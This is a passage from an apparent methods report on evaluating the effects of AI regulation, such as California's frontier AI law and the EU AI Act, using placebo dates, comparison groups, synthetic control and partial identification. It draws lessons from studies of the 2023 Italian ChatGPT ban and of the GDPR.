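If none of 19 placebo dates shows an effect as large as the real date's, p is 1/20, or 5%. This assumes that if the law had no effect, the real date was equally likely to have produced any of the 20 results.

For AI laws, the most informative placebo dates are earlier or later model releases. The evaluator can check whether practice changed more between the two models on either side of the law than between other consecutive models from the same company. This accounts for the fact that new versions usually bring some change. However, Anthropic's six Opus versions from May 2025 to May 2026 provide only five transitions, and only one spans the date California's law took effect. Even if that transition shows by far the largest improvement, the p-value can't be lower than 1/5.

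Testing more dates adds little information when neighbouring tests use almost the same data. If an evaluator tests every week of a two-year series, the 100 or so dates may contain only as much information as five or six independent ones. Dates shortly before the law are also unsuitable, because companies may already have been preparing for it. At much older dates, models were weaker and caused fewer incidents, so the jumps were probably smaller, and including them would make the law's effect look more unusual than it is.

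If the jump at the legal date is larger than those at placebo dates, when no law took effect, this shows that something unusual happened around the legal date. But a new model may have arrived at the same time as the law and caused the jump. Placebo dates are therefore better at exposing weak evidence than at confirming a law's effect. An evaluator who finds several equally large jumps at placebo dates should report them prominently, even if the regression's confidence interval excludes zero.

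### Outcomes that only the law or only the model affects

Lopez Bernal and colleagues also recommend a control outcome, which the intervention should not affect but other events at the same time might. For the Italian smoking ban, this could be admissions for broken hips. If these fell by 11% in the same month, something else must have reduced hospital admissions generally.

California's Act concerns catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It has little to do with whether a chatbot invents court cases. Suppose that after the law takes effect, the share of dangerous biological requests a company's models refuse rises by 10 percentage points, and the share of legal questions they answer without inventing cases rises by 7. If new models alone would have raised both shares equally, the law's effect is at most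 about 3 points.

Subtracting the change in a control outcome from the change in the outcome the law targets assumes that, without the law, both would have changed by the same amount. That assumption is hard to defend, because a new model may improve in one respect and get worse in another. The subtraction would then count an ordinary difference between two skills as an effect of the law. The law might also affect the control outcome. If a company hires more testers because of the law and they find errors of all kinds, both measures improve and the subtraction removes part of the law's benefit.

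Evaluators can test the assumption on earlier releases. If the two measures rose by similar amounts with each of the last five models and then diverged after the law, the control outcome is fairly convincing. If they had never moved together, the evaluator should choose another control. Evaluators should make this check before the law applies, because someone who chooses among 20 possible controls afterwards can find one that supports almost any conclusion.

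Matthay and colleagues suggest looking for an outcome that the policy being studied affects but other policies changed at the same time do not. They describe a study of the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit for working families on low incomes. States often change the credit together with other benefits, but families typically receive the credit between February and April, and the other benefits don't follow that pattern. Researchers could look for changes in health in those months.

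California's law similarly requires large developers to send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless they give the state another reasonable schedule, and to justify a material change to their safety framework within 30 days. A more capable model has no obvious effect on whether a company meets these deadlines. If companies carry out more internal assessments shortly before each summary is due, and did not do so at the same times in earlier years, the law is a much more likely explanation than a new model. The summaries are confidential, so the evaluator would need access to the companies' records or cooperation from the state.

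Compliance outcomes, such as whether companies submit their summaries on time, are the easiest to attribute to the law but the furthest from what the public cares about. A company can submit every summary on time and still release a dangerous model. To show that the paperwork reduced incidents, an evaluator would have to show what a particular assessment found, what the company changed because of it, and that the unchanged version would have been more harmful. For a single release, that evidence may be more informative than another regression on 24 months of data.

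## Finding a comparison when the law reaches every major developer

Developers that a law doesn't cover also release new models every few months. Comparing them with covered developers would let an evaluator subtract most of the effect of new models and attribute the remaining difference to the law. But frontier AI has almost no uncovered developers to use for comparison, because a handful of companies build nearly all the leading models, sell the same ones in most countries and are subject to the same laws.

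### Why so few developers are outside the law

A law on AI models usually applies to any company that offers its models in the territory, wherever it trained them. A developer in San Francisco with customers in Paris has duties under the EU AI Act. It could avoid those duties by leaving the European market, but few large companies would want to.

Companies may also follow a law in places where it doesn't apply, which is known as the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which builds on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's work, distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies change the products they sell outside the EU. In the de jure form, other governments copy the EU's rules. The de facto form is more likely if the EU market is too large to abandon, its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, the EU is competent at writing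 and enforcing them, and customers keep buying despite the added cost. Maintaining two versions of the product also has to be expensive, for example because the company would have to change a basic feature early in development.

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast before the AI Act passed, but their point about two versions helps predict which duties will spread. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great cost, and can hardly keep a tested version for Europe and an untested one for everybody else. A safety framework likewise covers the whole company. But a developer can turn on a filter or a label for AI-generated content in just one country, and it sends incident reports only to the authorities that require them. Comparisons between markets are therefore more promising for filters, labels and reports than for testing or governance.

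One company's compliance work often serves several laws. In July 2025, Anthropic said it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice, as PPC Land reported, and in December it published a framework for California's law. Developers that these laws don't cover can borrow from the same material. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template based mainly on the EU Code, so a small company anywhere can adopt European provisions by filling in the blanks.

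### Three states with the same companies

When states adopt similar laws at different times, evaluators often use the later states as a comparison for the earlier ones. If one state raised its minimum wage in 2026 and a second did so in 2027, evaluators could compare restaurants in the two states during the year when only the first had the higher wage. California's AI law took effect a year before those in New York and Illinois, but the later states don't offer the same comparison because the frontier developers that serve them also serve California.

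An evaluator might record five developers in each of the three states, which gives 15 rows of data a year. Suppose California's law raises every company's score for safety practice from 60 to 70 in 2026. Each company uses the same safety framework and testing team in every state, so its score in the New York row also rises from 60 to 70. Difference-in-differences subtracts the New York change from the California change, which gives 10 − 10 = 0, and the result would be zero whatever the law had achieved. Having 15 rows would also make this result look more reliable than it is, because they describe only five companies.

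The staggered dates are useful for studying duties that a company performs separately for each state. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's, so from 2027 the evaluator can compare how quickly a company reports the same incident to each state. The Illinois audits don't allow such a comparison, because the testing that an auditor examines for Illinois is the same testing that customers in New York depend on.

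### How spillovers shrink the estimate

Suppose every developer's score would rise by 3 points without any law, because testing tools are improving. The law adds 10 points for covered developers. Uncovered developers want to look equally responsible, so they adopt 60% of the change and gain 6 points from it. The evaluator sees:

covered developers: 3 + 10 = 13

comparison developers: 3 + 6 = 9

difference-in-differences: 13 − 9 = 4

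The design removes the general improvement of 3 points, as it should, but it also removes most of the law's effect. If s is the share of the effect that the comparison group adopts, and both groups would otherwise have improved equally:

reported effect = true effect × (1 − s)

An evaluator who knew s could divide by 1 − s to recover the true effect. A reported effect of 4 points would mean the following:

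| Share adopted by the comparison group | True effect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 points |
| 30% | 5.7 points |
| 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 20 points |

The correction also increases the statistical uncertainty. If the reported 4 points have a standard error of 2, the corrected 10 points have a standard error of 5, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20.

It is also hard to estimate s. The evaluator could list the law's new provisions and count how many the comparison developers adopted afterwards. If they adopted 12 of 20, 60% is a plausible value for s, although they may have chosen the 12 easiest.

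Spillovers can also make a law look more effective than it is. Customers who dislike safeguards might move to uncovered developers, which then loosen their safeguards to attract more such customers. If the comparison group loses 3 points as a result, this cancels its general improvement, and the evaluator reports an effect of 13 − 0 = 13 points instead of 10.

A legislature may care as much about a law's spillover to uncovered developers as about its effect on covered ones. If a law adds 10 points for five covered developers and 6 points for five uncovered ones, the average gain is 8 points, but the difference-in-differences estimate is only 4. The evaluator should therefore publish the change in each group as well as the difference between them.

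### Smaller developers, foreign developers and other products

Developers below the legal thresholds are the obvious comparison group. Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is doubtful here because small companies are at a different stage of growth. A company that grows from 50 to 500 employees will probably hire its first safety team whether or not a law requires it. The evaluator should check whether the two groups improved at similar rates over several releases before the law.

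A comparison with developers abroad requires the same assumption, and their own governments' rules must not change in the same period. The main candidates are Chinese. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, against the EU Code. The law may still cover these companies, because the EU rules also apply to models they place on the European market.

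Chinese developers also start from a different level, as their open models come with weaker safeguards, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026). Difference-in-differences allows the two groups to start at different levels, but the result may then depend on the scale used to measure change. Suppose covered developers' models refuse 90% of dangerous requests before the law and 95% after it, while Chinese models go from 40% to 60%. The covered group improved by 5 percentage points and the comparison group by 20, so the estimated effect is −15 points and the law appears to have done harm. But the covered group halved its failures, from 10% to 5%, while the comparison group cut them by only a third, from 60% to 40%, so on that scale the law appears to have helped. Unless the evaluator has a good reason to prefer one scale, they can't tell from these data whether the law helped or did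 harm.

A third option is to compare a company's regulated models with products the law does not cover, such as a small speech recogniser. The products share managers and bad publicity, so a change of leadership or a scandal should affect both. The evaluator has to assume that the company treats them separately, but spillovers are likely to be largest within a single company. The company may put everything through its new review procedure or move staff from one product to the other. If three testers move from the speech team to the regulated model, the evaluator would count three gained by one product and three lost by the other, and report a gain of six, although the company employs no more testers than before.

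### Weighted combinations

If no single developer resembles the covered ones, a mixture might. In the synthetic control method, the evaluator chooses weights for several comparison units so that their weighted average follows the regulated unit as closely as possible before the law. The same weighted average afterwards serves as the counterfactual. In this invented example, half of developer A and half of developer B reproduce the covered group's scores exactly:

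| Round | A | B | Half A, half B | Covered developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 42 | 66 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 46 | 74 | 60 | 60 |
| After the law | 50 | 80 | 65 | 71 |

The estimated effect is 71 − 65 = 6 points. This assumes that the mixture would have continued to match the covered group without the law, and that the law didn't affect A or B. If A or B adopted part of the change, the estimate shrinks, as it does in difference-in-differences.

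The method works best with a long series of measurements and many unaffected units. With only three rounds and a dozen candidates, some mixture will match the earlier scores by chance, so the match is weak evidence of what the next score would be. The standard version also can't match a unit that scores higher than all the others, because a weighted average never exceeds its highest component. Anthropic had the highest score in SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, so no mixture of the other companies could reproduce its score. Laws on frontier models apply mainly to companies like Anthropic.

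### Degrees of exposure

When the law covers everybody, the evaluator can still compare companies that had to change a great deal with companies that had to change little. Suppose one developer already met 80% of a law's requirements and another met 40%. Their exposure, the share they still had to meet, is 20% and 60%. After the law applies, their scores for safety practice rise by 4 and 16 points. A straight line through these two results is:

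change in score = −2 + 0.3 × exposure

The line predicts a fall of 2 points for a company that already met every requirement, which is the estimate of what would have happened without the law. The law's effect is then 6 points for the first developer and 18 for the second.

This assumes that the law's effect is proportional to exposure and that companies with more to do wouldn't have caught up without it. The second assumption is risky, since latecomers can copy what the leaders have worked out. If the gap between the two developers was closing by 5 points a year before the law, part of the 12-point difference in their improvement is ordinary catching up.

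Differences in companies' commitments are a weaker measure of exposure. PPC Land reported that OpenAI had committed to the EU Code while Meta had refused, citing legal uncertainties. But the AI Act binds both companies, so comparing them would at best show the effect of signing the Code. Meta also chose not to sign, probably for reasons that affect its safety practice in other ways.

### The same model in different markets

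An evaluator can compare one model's release across several markets instead of comparing companies. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), does this for 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It uses public sources to establish whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and why.

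The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26), so the study's total of 68 cases appears to count a release twice if it was affected in both markets. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

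Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data in training. Models for images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate is probably due to stricter enforcement and to regulators being slow to explain how the rules apply to language models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release.

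This design removes the difference between model generations, because each release serves as its own comparison. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, people in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app. Both groups got the same model, so an improvement in the technology can't explain the gap. The length of the delay depends on what counts as a release, however, because European software developers had access through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day.

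The study's attribution of delays to regulation is less certain than its counts. The researchers inferred the companies' reasons from public sources, and a company that wants looser rules has an incentive to blame regulation. GovAI's technical reports also don't go through formal peer review. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, still concludes that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules.

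Availability is also not a measure of safety. A 71-day delay is a loss to people who wanted the model. Whether it brought any benefit depends on what the company did in the meantime. If the company released the model unchanged, Europeans got the same risks ten weeks later. The comparison with the US also misses any delay that applies everywhere. If a developer holds back a worldwide launch for 30 days to finish a report for the EU's AI Office, the gap between the markets is zero even though the law delayed the model.

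The study's time period limits what it can show about the AI Act. The data include only the first ten months of the Act's rules for general-purpose models and end before the European Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Delays had also become rarer over the years, perhaps because the companies had become more commercial or because regulators had clarified the data protection rules. A simple before-and-after comparison might make this decline look like an effect of the AI Act.

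GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either market in the first five months of 2026. The true delay rate could still be above zero. If the period contained 40 independent releases, any rate up to about 7% would have at least a 5% chance of producing no delays.

Anyone who repeats the study with later data must account for changes in the American comparison. Companies now offer some models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations, and these don't count as public releases. GovAI also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. A gap between the US and Europe could then result from an American decision.

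The same approach could measure some safeguards directly. An evaluator could send identical dangerous requests to one model through accounts in Europe and the US in the same week. A higher refusal rate in Europe would suggest that the company added filters for that market. Equal rates would be ambiguous, because the company might have ignored the law or complied with it everywhere.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

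On 31 March 2023, shortly after a data leak at OpenAI, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Almost nobody had expected the order, so there was no compliance in advance. People in neighbouring countries kept their access.

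Economists used the ban to study how ChatGPT affects productivity. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported first results within three weeks of the order, using records from GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) also uses GitHub records, while *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines share prices.

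| Study | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | About 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France | Two workdays before and two after | Among users who named an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a software release fell by about half |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four workdays before and four after | No significant change in overall output; less experienced users were about 8% more likely to be productive on a given day |
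| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before the ban, four during it, four after | Output fell by 6.4%, and by 15.2% among the newest users |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Italian companies with more and less exposure to ChatGPT, and similar companies elsewhere in Europe | The four weeks of the ban | The more exposed companies' value fell by about 9% relative to the others |

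The studies cover short periods, so models had little time to change. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, before measurements began in either version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's GitHub study. The release fell within Bonabi and colleagues' baseline period, but GPT-4 reached all three countries they studied, so comparing the countries should remove most of its effect.

The studies disagree even though they cover thousands of people and include countries that were unaffected. Kreitmeir and Raschky first found that software releases fell by about 50%. They found no overall effect after they added users, a country and two more days both before and after the ban, and used broader measures of output. Their second version suggests that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest users did much worse.

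Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to capture how programmers work. But their own analysis found much the same decline in the first week of the ban as over the full four weeks, so the length of the period can't be the whole explanation. The studies also define experience differently, and one mainly records whether a person did anything on a given day, while the other counts how much they did.

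The estimated effect also depends on the baseline period. Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users with similar users abroad and tested whether the two groups had moved in parallel before the ban. None of the weekly differences was statistically significant, but Italian users' output, relative to that of the users abroad, was 6% to 7% higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the last week before it. Averaging their weekly figures gives a decline of about 6% when the baseline is all eight weeks before the ban, but about 4% when it is the last four. Part of the reported effect may therefore be a decline that began before the ban.

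Some Italians got round the ban. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured this with a form of synthetic control, using other EU countries as the comparison. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher than predicted on Google's scale of 0 to 100. Use of a hidden part of the Tor anonymity network rose by about 9% over the week. If 30% of the affected people keep their access, the estimate is only 70% of the effect on those who lose it, just as a spillover to the comparison group would shrink it. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their 2024 results as a lower bound. That holds only if getting round the ban takes no time or money, and in the first version they had suggested that programmers produced less because they spent time looking for ways round it.

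Researchers also have to check whether people had substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible in Italy, but Bonabi and colleagues found that Bard didn't reach Europe until July 2023 and Claude until May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available. Output fell by similar amounts in projects using languages that Copilot fully supported and in those using languages it didn't, so few programmers seem to have switched to it.

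Bertomeu and colleagues' result shows the main limit of comparing degrees of exposure. The more exposed companies lost about 9% relative to the less exposed, but the Italian stock market as a whole didn't change significantly. The ban may have shifted value between companies, for example by protecting established firms from new competitors, and the 9% doesn't measure Italy's total loss.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues made their best comparison between financial analysts in Italy and analysts abroad who covered the same Italian firm, so news about the firm reached both groups. Their peer-reviewed article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), reports that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than those abroad. They also ran the analysts' reports through software that detects AI-generated text and found that AI use in Italy had fallen. Before looking for an AI law's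 effect on incidents, evaluators should likewise confirm that the law changed what companies did.

California's law offers none of these advantages. Companies had months to prepare for it, its duties cover work that developers do once for the whole world, and it did not end after four weeks.

### Giving a range when no comparison is credible

If every candidate comparison fails, the evaluator can still work out the largest and smallest effects consistent with the data. Economists call this partial identification.

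In the spillover example, covered developers improved by 13 points, and difference-in-differences gave an estimate of 4. The before-and-after change is too high because it includes the general improvement, and the difference-in-differences estimate is too low because the comparison developers copied what the law requires. The true effect, 10 points, lies between them. An evaluator who didn't know the true effect could report a range of 4 to 13, provided that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount and neither would have got worse, and that the law didn't make the comparison developers worse.

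The second condition may not hold, because Zhu found that developers loosened existing commitments more often than they tightened them. If practice could have fallen by up to 3 points without the law, the upper end of the range rises from 13 to 16.

For a practice that a company either follows or doesn't, the evaluator can start with no assumptions and add them one at a time. Suppose five of ten developers published their test results before a law and nine do so afterwards:

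| Assumption added | Developers that would publish without the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10 | −1 to +9 |
| The law didn't stop anyone from publishing | 0 to 9 | 0 to +9 |
| The original five would have continued | 5 to 9 | 0 to +4 |
| Internal records show that two began only because of the law | 5 to 7 | +2 to +4 |

Readers can use the range that follows from the assumptions they accept. Someone who doubts the internal records is left with a range of 0 to 4 and can't rule out that the law did nothing. More data on the same ten companies' published results wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty is about what they would have done without the law.

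For a few duties, an evaluator can be nearly certain of the law's effect without a comparison group. Large developers send California confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and no company would have filed these with a state office that had no procedure for receiving them. If five companies file, the law caused all five filings. The evaluator can report that as a firm result and give a range of estimates for the law's effect on how thoroughly the companies tested their models.

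## What evaluations of the GDPR found, and how

The EU passed its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016, and regulators have been able to enforce it since 25 May 2018. It gives people in the EU the right to see, correct and delete the data organisations hold about them. Organisations need a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to collect or use this data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

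The GDPR affects AI directly, since data protection rules have delayed some AI releases in Europe. It is also a useful precedent for evaluating AI laws, because economists have studied it with most of the usual research designs, in an online industry that was changing quickly for other reasons. Their results often differ because they used different designs.

### Three difficulties

Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviews the first five years of this research, including several studies he co-wrote. He describes three difficulties: comparison groups are weak, compliance and enforcement are uneven, and the law itself reduces the data researchers need to judge it.

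Comparison groups are weak because the GDPR took effect in all 28 EU countries on the same day, and three neighbouring countries adopted it too. The law also covers companies elsewhere that serve people in the EU, such as a Canadian online shop that ships to France, and some international companies extended their new procedures to customers everywhere. Researchers therefore compare Europe with countries that differ from it in many ways. If Europe alone had gone into recession in the summer of 2018, they would often have mistaken the recession's effects for those of the GDPR.

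In surveys, most companies admitted that they did not yet comply with the GDPR when enforcement began. National regulators differed in their resources and in how strict they thought they should be. By September 2022 a public list contained 1,279 fines worth €2 billion in total, but most were for €10,000 or less. Regulators repeatedly criticised the way websites and their advertising partners obtained consent, but according to Johnson they did not fine that industry until the end of 2020. If a study finds no effect in 2019, the reason may therefore be that the duties do little good, or only that companies were ignoring them.

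The loss of data is harder to notice. People who refuse consent disappear from many of the records that researchers use, and they are not a random sample. Johnson describes a study in which Aridor and colleagues examined a company that collected search data from travel websites. After the GDPR, the company received data on fewer people, and those who remained had longer search histories. Suppose five users make 2 searches each and five make 10 each, an average of 6. If three of the light users refuse consent, the average for the other seven is 7.7, although nobody has searched more.

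The GDPR can also increase the number of recorded data breaches, just as a duty to report AI incidents increases the number of recorded incidents, because companies must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. In an earlier study of breach disclosure laws in American states, Romanosky and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring identity theft caused by breaches. A disclosure law has much less influence on whether victims notice the theft than on whether companies report a breach. They found that the laws had reduced this identity theft by 6.1%.

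### A fall in tracking that seemed to disappear

Most websites contain trackers, which are software from outside companies that places advertisements, counts visitors or loads videos. Many also follow people from one website to the next. Researchers can count trackers without asking the website's owner, so counting them is one of the easiest ways to see whether the GDPR changed what companies do.

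Several early studies found that websites used fewer outside technology vendors or cookies in May 2018 but returned to the old level within a few months. Peukert and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward, as in an interrupted time series. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg had no data on the earlier trend, so they compared the number of vendors shortly before and after enforcement began and found a fall of about 15%. They argued that only this short-run difference was good evidence of the GDPR's effect. The later rise could have come from weak enforcement and changing ideas of what the law required, but also from the ordinary growth of the industry.

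The GDPR failed if websites put their trackers back because nobody fined them, but it was still working if all websites were adding trackers and European ones would have added even more without it. A study that follows only European websites can't show which explanation is right.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, added a comparison group. They followed 294 website publishers every month from May 2017 to December 2019, stopping then because California's privacy law took effect in January 2020. They classed 67 publishers as European because of their web address or because most of their traffic came from the EU. The data came from people whose privacy tools recorded the trackers on each page they visited.

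| Average trackers per publisher | Before the GDPR | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU publishers | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Other publishers | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |

After the GDPR, the EU publishers had 22.8 trackers per website. They would have had 26.7 if they had added 10.1, as the other publishers did, so the estimated reduction is about 3.9 trackers, or 14.79%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 7.1 trackers. A simple before-and-after comparison of the EU publishers would instead suggest that the GDPR had added six trackers to each website.

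The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have added the same number of trackers without the GDPR. The other publishers more than doubled theirs, from a much lower starting point. If the EU publishers' count had grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 34.7 trackers, and the reduction would be 34%. Miller and colleagues also ran their regression on the logarithm of the number of trackers, which compares percentage growth. They present the result, −0.490, as confirmation of the main finding. It also shows a reduction, but one of about 39%, more than twice as large.

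It is also possible that the other publishers were simply catching up. To check this, the researchers tested a placebo date in each of the eleven months from June 2017 to April 2018. Ten of the estimates were not statistically significant, but they moved from +0.3 for the earliest date to −0.9, −1.6 and −1.9 for the last three, and the last was significant. Miller and colleagues think some publishers began to comply shortly before the deadline, but a gap that had started to close for other reasons would produce the same pattern. Leaving out March to June 2018 raises the estimated reduction to 4.5 trackers, which addresses early compliance but does not rule out catching up.

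The researchers removed 60 comparison publishers by hand because their number of trackers had changed unusually before the GDPR. This makes the two groups look more alike before the GDPR, so their similarity is weaker evidence that they would have stayed alike without it. The main sample also contains only publishers that appeared in the data every month. In a much larger sample of 29,735 publishers that entered and left the data, the GDPR reduced trackers by only about one per publisher.

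Every version of the overall comparison shows a reduction, so the GDPR probably held tracking down, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The effect also varied by type of tracker. Trackers that collect and share personal data fell by about 2.2 per publisher, but the number of advertising trackers did not fall significantly. Publishers also removed about one tracker each that their websites needed to work properly, which the law did not aim to do.

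### Separating visitors from websites

The GDPR's reach depends on where the website is and where the visitor is. A European publisher has to comply for all its visitors, while a publisher elsewhere has to comply only for visitors in the EU. Miller and colleagues used data that separated European from American visitors to the same 294 publishers. This gave four groups, and the GDPR applied to all of them except Americans on non-European websites. They used that group as the comparison for the other three:

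| Change in trackers due to the GDPR | EU visitors | US visitors |
|---|---|---|
| EU publishers | −2.9 | +0.3, not significant |
| Other publishers | −1.9 | Comparison group |

The lower row compares European and American visits to the same websites, so a change in a website's design or finances should affect both figures. Publishers outside Europe seem to have reduced tracking more for Europeans than for Americans. More surprisingly, the upper row shows no sign that European publishers reduced tracking for their American visitors, although the GDPR required them to protect those visitors too.

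The researchers conclude that the GDPR had only limited spillovers onto the websites in their comparison group, but their estimates don't show this. The estimate they consider least exposed to spillovers is 2.9, about a quarter smaller than the main estimate of 3.9. However, all three estimates use Americans on non-European websites as the comparison. If publishers had removed one tracker for those visitors because of the GDPR, each estimate would be one tracker too small, and comparing the estimates would not reveal the error. The data for the four groups also begin in April 2018, when some publishers had probably started to comply.

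The four-way split is still useful because it shows where websites distinguished between visitors. Without it, an evaluator might have classed European publishers as fully regulated and concluded that the GDPR had a weak effect, when it had a clear effect on one group of visitors and apparently none on the other.

### Investment, cloud computing and apps

Other researchers looked for economic effects. Johnson reports that Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in similar companies in the US, and used other countries as a second comparison. The number of EU deals fell by 26% relative to the US after enforcement began. The fall was larger for companies that worked with data, sold to consumers or were at an early stage, as one would expect if the GDPR caused it.

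However, the GDPR may also have changed investment in the US, because investors can easily move money across borders. The 26% estimate is too high if investors moved deals from Europe to the US, since it counts each of those deals twice, and too low if they became wary of data companies everywhere. A second study by the same team found that foreign investors withdrew from European companies more than local investors did. Some of the foreign investors may have invested at home instead, which would make the estimate too high.

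Demirer and colleagues studied how much data companies keep and process, which is closer to the purpose of the GDPR. They used records from Microsoft's cloud computing service and again compared the EU with the US. Johnson reports that in the second year of enforcement European companies stored 26% less data than they otherwise would have, and used 15% less computing. These effects had grown since the first year, so a study that ended after a few months would have missed much of them. But if some European companies moved their data to a competitor or to their own computers, Microsoft's records would show a fall even though those companies held as much data as before.

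Janssen and colleagues compared the number of apps that entered and left Google's store for Android phones before and after enforcement began, and found that more apps left and fewer arrived. Johnson describes these effects as larger than those in a British study by Koutroumpis and colleagues, which compared industries that the data protection authority investigated often with those it investigated rarely. In the industries investigated often, the entry rate of new companies fell by 12% and the rate of closures rose by 13%, relative to the others.

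Janssen and colleagues had no comparison group, and one is hard to find because almost any app in a worldwide store may have users in Europe. They therefore could not separate the GDPR's effects from those of any change Google made to its own rules in the same months. They also surveyed German app developers, which is sensible without a comparison group because developers can at least give their reasons for leaving. Whether an app's departure is a loss is also hard to judge. Janssen and colleagues argue that consumers lost because they had fewer new products to choose from. But if an app made its money by selling its users' data, a supporter of the GDPR might count its disappearance as a success.

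### Missing visitors and the year-earlier comparison

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver used data from Adobe Analytics, a service that websites use to count their visits, page views and sales. After the GDPR took effect, the recorded figures for European users fell by about 12%. People may have visited these websites less, for example because the websites could no longer send them personalised advertising, or they may have visited as often as before but refused consent, so Adobe no longer recorded them.

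The researchers couldn't observe the people missing from the data, so they calculated the smallest and largest real effects consistent with it. Their result, quoted in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024), was that recorded page views fell by 11.7%, while the real fall was between 0% and 8.1%. Missing data therefore accounted for at least 30% of the recorded fall, and possibly all of it. An evaluator who relied on the recorded figure alone would have reported a harm that may not have occurred.

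In their research on website traffic, Johnson and his co-authors also found a way to do without foreign websites. They used the same websites in the previous year as the comparison. An invented example shows how this works:

| Weekly visits to one website | Spring | Summer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10% |
| 2018 | 120,000 | 96,000 | −20% |

A before-and-after comparison for 2018 shows a 20% fall in visits. But the website also lost 10% of its visits in the summer of 2017, when its readers were on holiday. Subtracting the 2017 change gives an estimated GDPR effect of a 10 percentage point fall. The website had more visitors throughout 2018 than in 2017, but this doesn't distort the estimate because the method compares changes within each year.

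This design removes each website's usual seasonal pattern. It also avoids spillovers to the comparison group, since enforcement in May 2018 couldn't change what happened in the summer of 2017. But it assumes that the two summers would have been alike without the GDPR. For a sports website, for instance, the comparison would count some of the visits brought by the football World Cup in June and July 2018 as an effect of the GDPR.

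Miller and colleagues studied more websites over a longer period, covering 6,387 websites in 24 industries from July 2017 to December 2019. For each regulated group of visitors to a website, they built a weighted comparison from five unregulated groups in the same industry that had similar traffic before the GDPR. Weekly visits were on average 4.88% lower than the comparison three months after enforcement began, and 10.02% lower after 18 months.

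People who refuse consent could distort this result too, so the researchers treat it as an upper limit on the real fall. They also checked whether websites were counting one person as several because they could no longer recognise returning visitors. That error would raise the number of visitors and lower the number of visits per visitor. But after 18 months the number of visitors had fallen by 6.61% and visits per visitor by only 0.59%. This is good evidence against double counting, but people who vanish from the records would also reduce the number of visitors. A check against traffic data that did not depend on consent is more reassuring, because it showed a similar decline.

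Changes in visits varied widely around the average. The smallest tenth of the websites lost 21.49% of their visits. After 18 months, visits had fallen significantly at 55% of all websites and risen significantly at 24%. Miller and colleagues suggest that people moved from some websites to others. That is plausible, but some of these gains and losses would probably have occurred without the GDPR, because a comparison based on five other websites can hardly predict which websites will become popular over a year and a half.

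### Two later privacy laws

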